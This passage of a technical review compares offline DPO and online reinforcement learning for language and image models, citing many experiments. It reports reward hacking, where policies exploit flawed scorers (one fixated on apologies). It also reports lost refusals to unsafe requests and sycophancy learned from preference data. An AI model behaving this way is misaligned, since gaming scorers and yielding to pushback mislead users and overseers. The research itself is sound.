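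For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, the developers combined delta-learning pairs with pairs ranked by a judge, and each kind produced gains that the other did not.

### One pair of models or many

Delta learning gave much weaker results in Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started from the preference data for an earlier model, Olmo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced every pair with responses from one larger and one smaller model of the same family, and repeated this with five such pairs of models. They also built a dataset from nine models without a judge, using the models' benchmark scores to decide whose response to prefer. The table gives the average change in points over seven benchmarks:

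| Trained model | Many models, with a judge | One pair of models (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Qwen2-1.5B gained only 0.17 points with the two Qwen 3 models that Olmo 3 used. Olmo 2 1B, for which the dataset was designed, gained 4.80 points from the original data but lost 0.14 on average with a single pair of models, so unsuitable prompts alone do not explain the poor results.

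Curci and colleagues attribute the difference to habits that identify the author. If the chosen response always comes from the same model, the policy can lower its loss by learning that model's style. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who always guesses that the response with bold text is the chosen one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, will be right with probability

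$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected responses contain bold text. Guessing whether a response was chosen by checking for bold text is then right 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs does not change this. If the data come from many models, a model that often uses bold text will sometimes write the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, which makes bold text a less reliable clue.

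Length is one such clue. The chosen response was longer in 81% of pairs from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, compared with 55% in the original dataset. Curci and colleagues used length-normalised DPO, as the Olmo 3 developers did, but this correction was not enough to make single-pair data competitive. Pairs from Olmo 2 models had almost no length bias but still did worse than the original data for three of the four models in the table. Formatting could still reveal which model wrote a response. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text and answer markers separated one pair of models perfectly.

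The policies also learned to rank the single-pair data much more accurately than the original data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. This fits the explanation, but Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic clues and retrain, so they have not shown that the clues caused the poor results. The comparison with the original dataset also does not isolate the effect of the number of models, because that data had also been labelled by a judge. Using nine models without a judge closed about a third of the gap for Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, but did not help Mistral.

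These results are hard to reconcile with those of Melikidze and colleagues, whose best DPO average came from always preferring Qwen 3 32B to Qwen 3 0.6B. The choice of benchmarks may matter, since Curci and colleagues did not use a judged chat test, where Olmo 3 gained most from DPO. They also extended their search to learning rates as low as $10^{-8}$, because single-pair data damaged the models at ordinary rates. Mistral's scores on four of the seven benchmarks did not change with the Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B pairs, which suggests that training barely altered the model. Olmo 3's pairs also contained long reasoning, which Curci and colleagues had switched off. Longer traces may contain more differences worth learning, though nobody in these studies tested that directly. Single-pair data may also pass on habits such as sycophancy, which the next section covers.

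### How much the chosen response matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give almost the opposite advice to delta learning. They argue that the quality of the chosen response largely determines the result, and that the rejected one matters much less. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and varied one side of the pair at a time. The trained model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after the Tulu 3 version of SFT, which scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval. With UltraFeedback prompts, the scores after DPO were:

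| Quality of the response that varies | Chosen varies, rejected is the worst | Rejected varies, chosen is the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |

Pairing the best response with the worst gave 36.5. Improving the chosen response could therefore add more than 10 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 3. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and used worse rejected ones to widen the quality gap, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

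They also studied a partly online version of DPO, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. They prove that this is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen responses when $\beta$ is small. The weight on each pair is then close to 0.5, and the gradients of the rejected responses average out to roughly zero, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. Pushing down every response in proportion to how often the policy generates it therefore has no overall effect. In their experiment, this version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen responses. Sampling new rejected responses throughout training therefore helps little if the chosen ones never change.

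Pan and colleagues describe the quality of the chosen responses as a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. Their own formula for the best policy suggests otherwise. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, minimising the DPO loss gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

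Suppose 60% of chosen responses are good, while 50% of rejected responses and 50% of the reference policy's responses are. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes good responses 60% of the time, the same as the chosen data. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the 3-to-2 ratio of good to bad responses to the tenth power, so 98% of the policy's responses are good. A consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses can thus make the policy much better than the responses it learned from, as delta learning requires. The formula amplifies bold text in the same way if 60% of chosen responses and 50% of rejected ones use it. Curci and colleagues describe this danger.

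Experiments still conflict on how bad the rejected response should be. Olmo 3's developers made it as poor as they could, while Pan and colleagues found that its quality hardly mattered. The most likely reason is that the models differed in how much they could still gain from imitation. SFT on the best responses nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score of Pan and colleagues' model, but imitation made Olmo 3 Think worse, so the contrast between chosen and rejected responses was the only useful signal left. A direct test would vary the quality of the rejected responses for one model at several points in its training.

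A small amount of on-policy data also helped. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with the model's own responses, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

### Fine-tuning before DPO

When another model wrote the chosen responses, SFT on them before DPO can make them more probable under the policy. Rafailov and colleagues recommended this for public datasets. Using the resulting model as the new reference also reduces the KL penalty for favouring such responses, but nothing in the DPO loss then limits how far the policy moves from the pre-SFT model.

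The preference loss can also include an SFT term, which raises the probability of the chosen response. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds one to keep the policy from collapsing. Lanchantin and colleagues had found no benefit from a similar term on text.

Yu and colleagues also show that familiar responses are not enough if the labels are poor. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that answers questions about images, on pairs of its own responses. A judge scored each response against a checklist written for that question, with separate items for essential facts and useful extras. The model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 81.1 to 82.7. When they selected pairs by outcome instead, the average fell to 75.8, although the responses still came from the model. Because the checklists do not depend on the model being trained, developers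 can reuse them to label another model's responses.

### Research agents trained offline

Fresh samples are especially expensive for research agents, which answer a question by searching the web and reading pages over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B without any online reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 successful searches by stronger models. This model then made several attempts at each new task, and a judge scored them. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. The pairs were therefore on-policy when DPO began, but they stayed fixed afterwards.

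The table compares the agent with WebExplorer-8B, which did use online reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
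| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score by 1.0 to 3.9 points, and each agent led on three of the benchmarks. OffSeeker also narrowly beat a second agent trained with online reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter WebSailor, on the Chinese version of BrowseComp (26.6 to 25.5).

Online training can produce much larger gains than this, however. Zhou and colleagues also list results for WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, before and after online reinforcement learning. It gained 8.1 points on GAIA and 15.8 on the Chinese BrowseComp, compared with 3.9 and 2.4 from OffSeeker's DPO stage. Online training barely improved DeepDive-9B's BrowseComp score, so the benefit varies widely between systems. The agents also differ in their training questions and starting models, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect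 of online data.

The case for offline training is stronger on cost. In a trial with GRPO, 50 training steps used about 350 dollars' worth of web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of offline training at zero, but this appears to leave out the searches needed to collect the data. At their price of a dollar per 1,000 searches, 33,000 attempts with about 11 tool calls each would cost up to 360 dollars, before counting failed attempts or the pairs for DPO. The saving comes from paying for the searches only once, since other researchers can train on the published data.

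### Where released models use offline DPO

Olmo 3 Think was trained with SFT, then offline DPO, then reinforcement learning. Its developers note that most earlier open reasoning models left out preference training, except SmolLM3, which used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. OffSeeker's training also ends with DPO.

Limite 1B, another 2026 model, also uses DPO. For the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, offline DPO worked best when an online stage followed it. Zephyr likewise improved most when it trained first on other models' responses and then on its own.

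## What goes wrong in offline and online training?

Both offline and online training can improve the training objective while making the model worse. In offline training, even the chosen responses can become less likely, and the probability they lose may shift to responses that nobody has judged. In online training, the policy can find responses that its scorer overrates. A preference dataset can also pass on a trait that no single pair displays.

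### How a chosen response loses probability

If $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 5, the implicit rewards are −0.1 and −0.5. The margin is then 0.4, and the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.513. But the policy is now only 37% as likely to generate the chosen response as before, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier.

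Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must gain what these two lose. If each started at 10%, they end at 3.7% and 0.07%, and all other responses together rise from 80% to 96%. This is harmless if the responses that gain are paraphrases of the chosen one, but dangerous if they mean the opposite.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied the simplest possible case. A model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement, and they trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The chosen token lost probability in every run. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

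| Model | Chosen and rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |

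The opposite meaning gained when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. The model represents each token as a vector, and a token scores highly when its vector points the same way as the model's internal state. A DPO update moves that state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors have one coordinate for agreement and one for emphasis, with "yes" at (1, 0), "no" at (−1, 0) and "never" at (−1.2, 1). Then "no" minus "never" is (0.2, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "never" by −1.24, "no" by −0.2 and "yes" by +0.2. The model now prefers "no" to "never" more strongly, as intended, but it has also moved towards "yes". (In real training the token vectors change too.)

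### Similar pairs and lost refusals

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal states:

$$\text{CHES} = h_c \cdot h_r - \lVert h_c \rVert^2$$

Here $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the sums of those states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, but gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

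They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge preferred refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. Training instead reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

These pairs came from the models themselves, so using a model's own responses does not prevent displacement. However, the dataset was fixed, whereas in online training a policy that began to comply would produce harmful responses for the judge to reject. That should limit the damage, but this experiment did not test it.

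Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to learn from the similar pairs instead of discarding them. They make small random changes to the model, check which ones make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine those results into an update.

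### When a response should become more likely

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition for a response's probability to rise after one training step. The response's actual win rate against the responses it is compared with must exceed the win rate predicted by the policy's implicit rewards. For example, if the implicit reward margin is 0.4, the predicted win rate is 60%. The step then makes the response more likely if it wins 73% of its comparisons and less likely if it wins 50%. A response that never appears in the data gets no direct update.

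A response that has won its only comparison has a win rate of 100%. Any finite margin predicts a lower rate, so the response should always become more likely. It did when Kim, Bai and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, but when they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarity between responses, because an update meant for one response also changes the probability of others, an effect the condition leaves out.

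The token experiments are consistent with the single-pair result because they ran for many steps, and most of the chosen tokens started with probabilities too high to rise much.

### Is the loss itself to blame?

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) argues that displacement comes from the loss and not just from offline data. DPO rewards a larger ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and lowering the rejected probability is the easier way to get it. Suppose the chosen response starts at 40% and the rejected one at 10%. Raising the chosen response to 100% would add only 0.92 to the log of this ratio. Cutting the rejected response to 1% adds 2.3, and cutting it further adds more without limit.

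This proves that the loss permits displacement, but the loss does not always produce it. Razin and colleagues found none when they trained on more clearly contrasting pairs, and Lanchantin and colleagues saw little in their online runs. The data therefore seem to play a large part in how much displacement occurs.

Changing the loss can reduce that freedom. Bounded DPO, from Cho and colleagues, replaces the rejected response's probability under the policy with a mixture:

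$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most 0.69 to the log-ratio difference. Any further increase has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response. In the opening example, the bounded loss would rise from 0.693 to 0.709 instead of falling. As long as the loss on a single pair keeps decreasing, the chosen response cannot drop below half its reference probability.

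On IFEval, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 27.2 with bounded DPO and 25.3 with DPO, while a 7-billion-parameter one scored 74.3 and 72.7. On GSM8K, the smaller model solved 30.0% of problems with bounded DPO and 27.5% with DPO. Each result comes from one training run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of two points could be noise. The bounded loss also has an extreme optimum, which puts all the probability on the chosen response when there is one pair per prompt.

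Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for drift instead. An f-divergence averages a function $f$ of the ratio $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference policy. KL divergence uses $f(t) = t \log t$. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset. Since $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 0.37$, that penalty is smallest when training cuts those responses to 37% of their reference probability, the same fall as in the opening example.

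SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, uses $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. This replaces DPO's $\log t$ with $(\log t)/t$ in the loss. If the chosen response's probability stays the same, a margin of 0.4 requires the rejected log-probability to fall by only 1.2 instead of 4, so the updates shrink sooner. In experiments, chosen responses still lost probability, but less than with DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass over the data, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO.

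### Offline over-optimisation and the limits of KL

Displacement is one way a policy can fit a fixed dataset without improving. More generally, offline training can exploit anything the preference pairs leave undetermined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation with three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. This agrees with the curves from Tang and colleagues.

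Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether the data contain too little information or the algorithms use it badly. They partly blame the algorithms, because a KL penalty grows too slowly as the policy moves away from the data.

Suppose a policy keeps only the highest-scoring 1% of the reference policy's responses, making each 100 times as likely. The KL divergence is 4.6. If the learned reward has a typical error of 0.1 on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses can be as large as 1. If the policy keeps only the top 0.01%, the KL divergence doubles to 9.2, but the average error can reach 10. The chi-squared divergence tracks this risk better because it depends on the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the new policy's responses, which rises from 100 to 10,000.

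Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), adds this divergence to the KL penalty. In the DPO loss, this means replacing $\log t$ with

$$\phi(t) = t + \log t$$

χPO also clips the resulting margin. To reach a margin of 0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ by raising only the chosen response's probability, DPO has to make that response 148 times as likely, while χPO has to make it only 4.5 times as likely. With rewards between 0 and 1, the added penalty also lowers the maximum factor by which the best policy can multiply a response's reference probability, from about 22,000 to roughly 11.

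χPO provably competes with any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO has no such guarantee. However, χPO's error bound still has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities that developers don't know. χPO also cannot discover good responses that the data do not cover.

Pipano and colleagues compared all three losses by training Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives win rates in per cent against the starting model:

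| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

Both alternatives to DPO prevented most of the damage from long training, but neither clearly improved on the starting model. Stopping DPO after one pass over the data worked just as well. All three losses used standard DPO settings, so tuning might help the two alternatives.

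### Online training searches for the scorer's mistakes

Online training scores the policy's new responses, so an accurate scorer can correct bad ones. But the policy may find responses that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* using a proxy scorer and a "gold" one, an approach Tang and colleagues also used.

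An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three outputs with quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, which the starting model produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. If only the worst output has that feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the best policy then gives:

| $\beta$ | Share of the worst output | Average quality |
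|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation helps, because the reward correctly ranks the two common outputs. Stronger optimisation finds the rare output that it ranks wrongly.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in a real training run, where the rewards came from checklists. On medical questions unlike those used for training, the proxy and gold scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, so the policy was worse after 600 steps than at its peak. The proxy score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

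The flaw that the policy exploits can be very simple. In a run described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy kept producing them until training collapsed.

A better reward model may only delay over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. Reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but this advantage often shrinks or reverses once a policy is trained against them. High accuracy on existing responses therefore doesn't show that a reward model is safe to optimise against.

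### Signs of trouble

The same measurements can mean different things in the two settings:

| Measurement | Offline training | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen responses | A fall reveals displacement, at no extra cost | Harder to follow, because the responses keep changing |
| KL divergence | A rise shows drift from the reference, but measuring it requires new samples | A rise means the scorer may be rating unfamiliar text |
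| Response length | Only new samples reveal a change | Steady growth or sudden collapse suggests an exploit |
| Entropy | Needs new samples too | A fall shows less variety, not necessarily over-optimisation |
| Held-out benchmarks | Can fall while the loss improves | Can fall while the reward or win rate improves |
| A second judge | Tests whether a lower loss means better responses | Disagreement with the training scorer suggests an exploit |

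No single measurement is enough to show whether training has harmed a model. When Cho and colleagues added an SFT term to DPO, the chosen responses became more likely, but the policy still drifted far from the reference. A fall in entropy is the weakest sign of harm, since entropy also fell in Lanchantin and colleagues' successful mathematics runs. Held-out benchmarks and a second judge give more direct evidence. Benchmarks revealed the loss of ability under weak judges in Oh and colleagues' experiments, but they only detect damage to the abilities they test. A second judge helps only if it does not share the first judge's biases.

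### Sycophancy from neutral data

Any of these measurements could miss a change in character. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied one such change in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model then changed to wrong ones.

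The rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage. To find the cause, they retrained the SFT model on different parts of the preference data:

| Training after SFT | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, Qwen 3 32B chosen over Qwen 3 0.6B | 38.1% |
| DPO, the same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO, pairs that GPT-4.1 chose from 23 models' responses | 21.1% |
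| SFT on the chosen responses from the full dataset | 21.3% |

Reversing the labels is a strong control because it leaves the text unchanged. But it also cut the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its answers no longer gave a clear choice. Six other contrastive losses, including IPO and SimPO, produced rates between 32% and 45%, so the effect is not specific to DPO.

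The trained model was far more sycophantic than Qwen 3 32B, whose rate was 13.6%. A trained model's rate seems to depend on the ratio between the two source models' rates, which was large here because Qwen 3 0.6B's rate was only 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of source models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. When the chosen responses came from Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) and the rejected ones from Olmo 2 32B (27.1%), the ratio was much smaller, and the trained model's rate was only 17.9%. This fits the formula in the previous section, in which DPO amplifies differences between the sources of chosen and rejected responses.

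The effect also appeared in Tulu 3. Training on its original preference data, which a judge had labelled, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Training on the two Qwen models' responses to the same prompts raised it to 27.0%.

Every first answer in the test was correct, so the test cannot separate deference to the user from a general readiness to change answers. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so the increase was limited to objections that did not suggest another answer. The results also cover only trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

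### Why reading the dataset would not help

Blank and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 preference data for examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. In 11 of these, the user corrected a fact, and the model never abandoned a correct answer. A language model acting as judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the data would conclude that it discourages sycophancy.

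Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked to the behaviour also had little effect. Training on random samples showed that the signal was spread throughout the data. A sample of 10,000 pairs raised the rate only to 14.3%, but one of 75,000 raised it to 31.1%, about as high as the full dataset did.

Reading a dataset can catch bad labels and harmful text, but it cannot rule out a trait that emerges only from the differences between chosen and rejected responses across thousands of pairs. Developers would have to test the source models for the trait before training and the trained model afterwards. A small pilot run could miss the problem, as the result with 10,000 pairs shows. Blank and colleagues recommend using source models with similar sycophancy rates, or having a judge select from a large pool.

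Training on pairs of the model's own responses might avoid this kind of transfer, because there would be no difference between source models to amplify. But the model's existing sycophancy would probably remain, since nothing in the pairs would consistently oppose it, and a judge that slightly favours agreement could still create a difference in sycophancy between chosen and rejected responses. Blank and colleagues did not test self-generated pairs. A test could have the SFT model write both responses to the same prompts, have several judges label them, and measure sycophancy before and after DPO.

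## Which works better for image generation?

Neither method is clearly better for images. In the most direct comparison, offline DPO scored higher on the benchmark that supplied its training prompts, while GRPO scored slightly higher on a benchmark with different prompts. Later work has made online training of image models more stable, and developers now often combine the two methods in the models they release.

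### How images differ from text

DPO and GRPO use the same losses for images as for text, but an image from Janus-Pro always has 576 tokens, however simple the prompt. The policy therefore cannot exploit a scorer by generating longer outputs, or collapse into very short ones. But many of the tokens describe background that has little to do with the prompt, and GRPO gives all 576 the same advantage.

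Images are also harder to score. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, but many different pictures could show a red book beside a yellow vase, so researchers mostly rely on learned scorers. Some, such as HPS and ImageReward, were trained on people's rankings of images, and their scores combine visual appeal with how well the picture matches the prompt. Others, such as UnifiedReward, use a multimodal language model to assess the picture. Programs can check a few properties more directly, for example by detecting the requested objects or reading any text in the image.

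Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, warn that visual reward models are especially easy to exploit.

### Janus-Pro trained both ways

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, trained Janus-Pro with GRPO and with DPO on 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, which describe several objects with particular colours, shapes, textures and positions. For each prompt, the model generated four images and a reward model scored them. GRPO used all four images, while DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair.

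They tested the results on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, whose short prompts all begin with "a photo of". Neither method trained on GenEval prompts. The metric reward in the table is T2I-CompBench's own scoring software, and the fine-tuned ORM is another scorer based on a multimodal model:

| Reward | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
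| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 55.10 | 53.11 | – | – |
| Metric reward | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

DPO led on T2I-CompBench under every reward, by 2.0 to 7.8 points. Its lead was largest with the metric reward, where the training signal and the test were the same measurement, so that result is stronger evidence of how effectively DPO optimised the score than of whether the images looked better.

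On GenEval, GRPO scored 0.6 to 1.9 points higher than DPO, which fell slightly below the starting model with two of the four rewards. These differences are small, and the study gives no error estimates. A score near 80 on 2,000 independent images would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. GRPO's lead with all four rewards is better evidence of an advantage than any single gap.

DPO and GRPO took about the same time here, because the model had to generate its own pairs for DPO. On eight A100 GPUs, the whole process with HPS took 2.99 hours for DPO and 2.92 for GRPO. The times were 2.25 and 2.55 hours with ImageReward, and 3.97 and 4.03 with UnifiedReward. With HPS, generating and scoring the images took 78% of DPO's time, and training took 0.67 hours. DPO would save time if the scored images already existed or if developers reused them for several runs.

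### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Tong and colleagues conclude that GRPO generalises better to unfamiliar prompts. The category scores suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With HPS as the reward, the GenEval results were:

| GenEval category | Starting model | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 54.37 | 48.12 | 60.62 |
| Position | 76.25 | 67.25 | 78.75 |
| Giving each object the right colour | 63.50 | 70.25 | 63.00 |

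Under all four rewards, DPO was better than GRPO at giving objects the right colours, even though the prompts were unfamiliar, but it was worse at counting. The T2I-CompBench average includes colour, shape and texture but not counting, so it favours the skills that DPO improved most. The two benchmarks may give different results partly because they test different skills.

Another possibility is that DPO moved further from the starting model. Greater drift could raise the score on the training benchmark and lower it elsewhere, since performance can fall again once a policy drifts too far, as it did in Tang and colleagues' text experiments. Tong and colleagues do not report the KL divergence of their models, so their results cannot rule this out.

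The DPO result on T2I-CompBench is still surprising, since offline DPO did worse than online methods on the training tasks in Lanchantin and colleagues' text experiments. Both studies used self-generated offline pairs, so the source of the responses cannot explain the difference. The image run was probably short enough that its pairs had little time to become stale.

A weak GRPO run could also explain it, but there is some evidence against this. In *STAGE* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), ordinary GRPO with a mixture of three rewards brought Janus-Pro to an average of about 53.1 over the same six T2I-CompBench categories. That matches the best of Tong and colleagues' GRPO results and is still below every DPO result in the first table, although the rewards and other settings differed.

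The two methods in the study also differed in both their loss and their training data. GRPO generated new images throughout training, while DPO used a fixed set, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. Running DPO online, with new pairs at every step, would separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

### More images, prompts and rounds

Tong and colleagues then tried three ways of using more compute, always with HPS as the reward: generating more images per prompt, adding prompts written by GPT-4o, and training for further rounds. Each further round of DPO used new preference pairs and a new reference model. GRPO already generates new images during training, so its further rounds changed only the reference model.

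| Setting | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 4 images, 5,600 prompts | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| 8 images | 55.17 | 51.06 | 79.24 | 80.29 |
| 12 images | 54.39 | 51.85 | 77.84 | 78.99 |
| 16 images | 52.85 | 51.99 | 75.30 | 78.50 |
| Twice the prompts | 54.12 | 50.67 | 78.88 | 80.28 |
| Three times the prompts | 54.30 | 51.11 | 79.25 | 78.21 |
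| One further round | 55.07 | 50.71 | 77.63 | 79.35 |
| Two further rounds | 55.19 | 51.30 | 78.16 | 78.79 |
| Three further rounds | 55.28 | 51.45 | 77.45 | 78.21 |

(The paper misprints DPO's overall GenEval score for eight images. The figure here is the average of the six category scores, which agrees with the gain stated in the text.)

DPO did best with eight images per prompt. With 16, its GenEval score fell almost 3 points below the starting model's. This is probably because a larger set is more likely to contain an image that the scorer badly overrates, which DPO then uses as its only good example. GRPO's score fell less, perhaps because it spreads its update over the whole group.

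Extra training prompts helped DPO on both benchmarks. With three times as many prompts, DPO beat GRPO on GenEval by about a point, reversing the original result. GRPO's better generalisation therefore depended on the size of the training set.

Further rounds of DPO steadily raised the T2I-CompBench score, though most of the gain came in the first. The GenEval score rose for two rounds before falling by 0.7 points in the third. Tong and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting to the training preferences, but the score was still slightly above that of the original run. GRPO's GenEval score fell by more, from 79.35 after one further round to 78.21 after three.

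A further round of DPO, with new images for the old prompts, roughly doubled the compute, as did doubling the number of prompts. The further round added 1.2 points on T2I-CompBench and 0.3 on GenEval, while the extra prompts added 0.2 and 1.6. This rough comparison suggests that new prompts helped generalisation more than new images did.

### The choice of scorer

The reward model mattered about as much as the training method. Replacing HPS with UnifiedReward raised the GenEval score by 2.7 points for DPO and 1.8 for GRPO, while the average gap between DPO and GRPO was 1.3 points.

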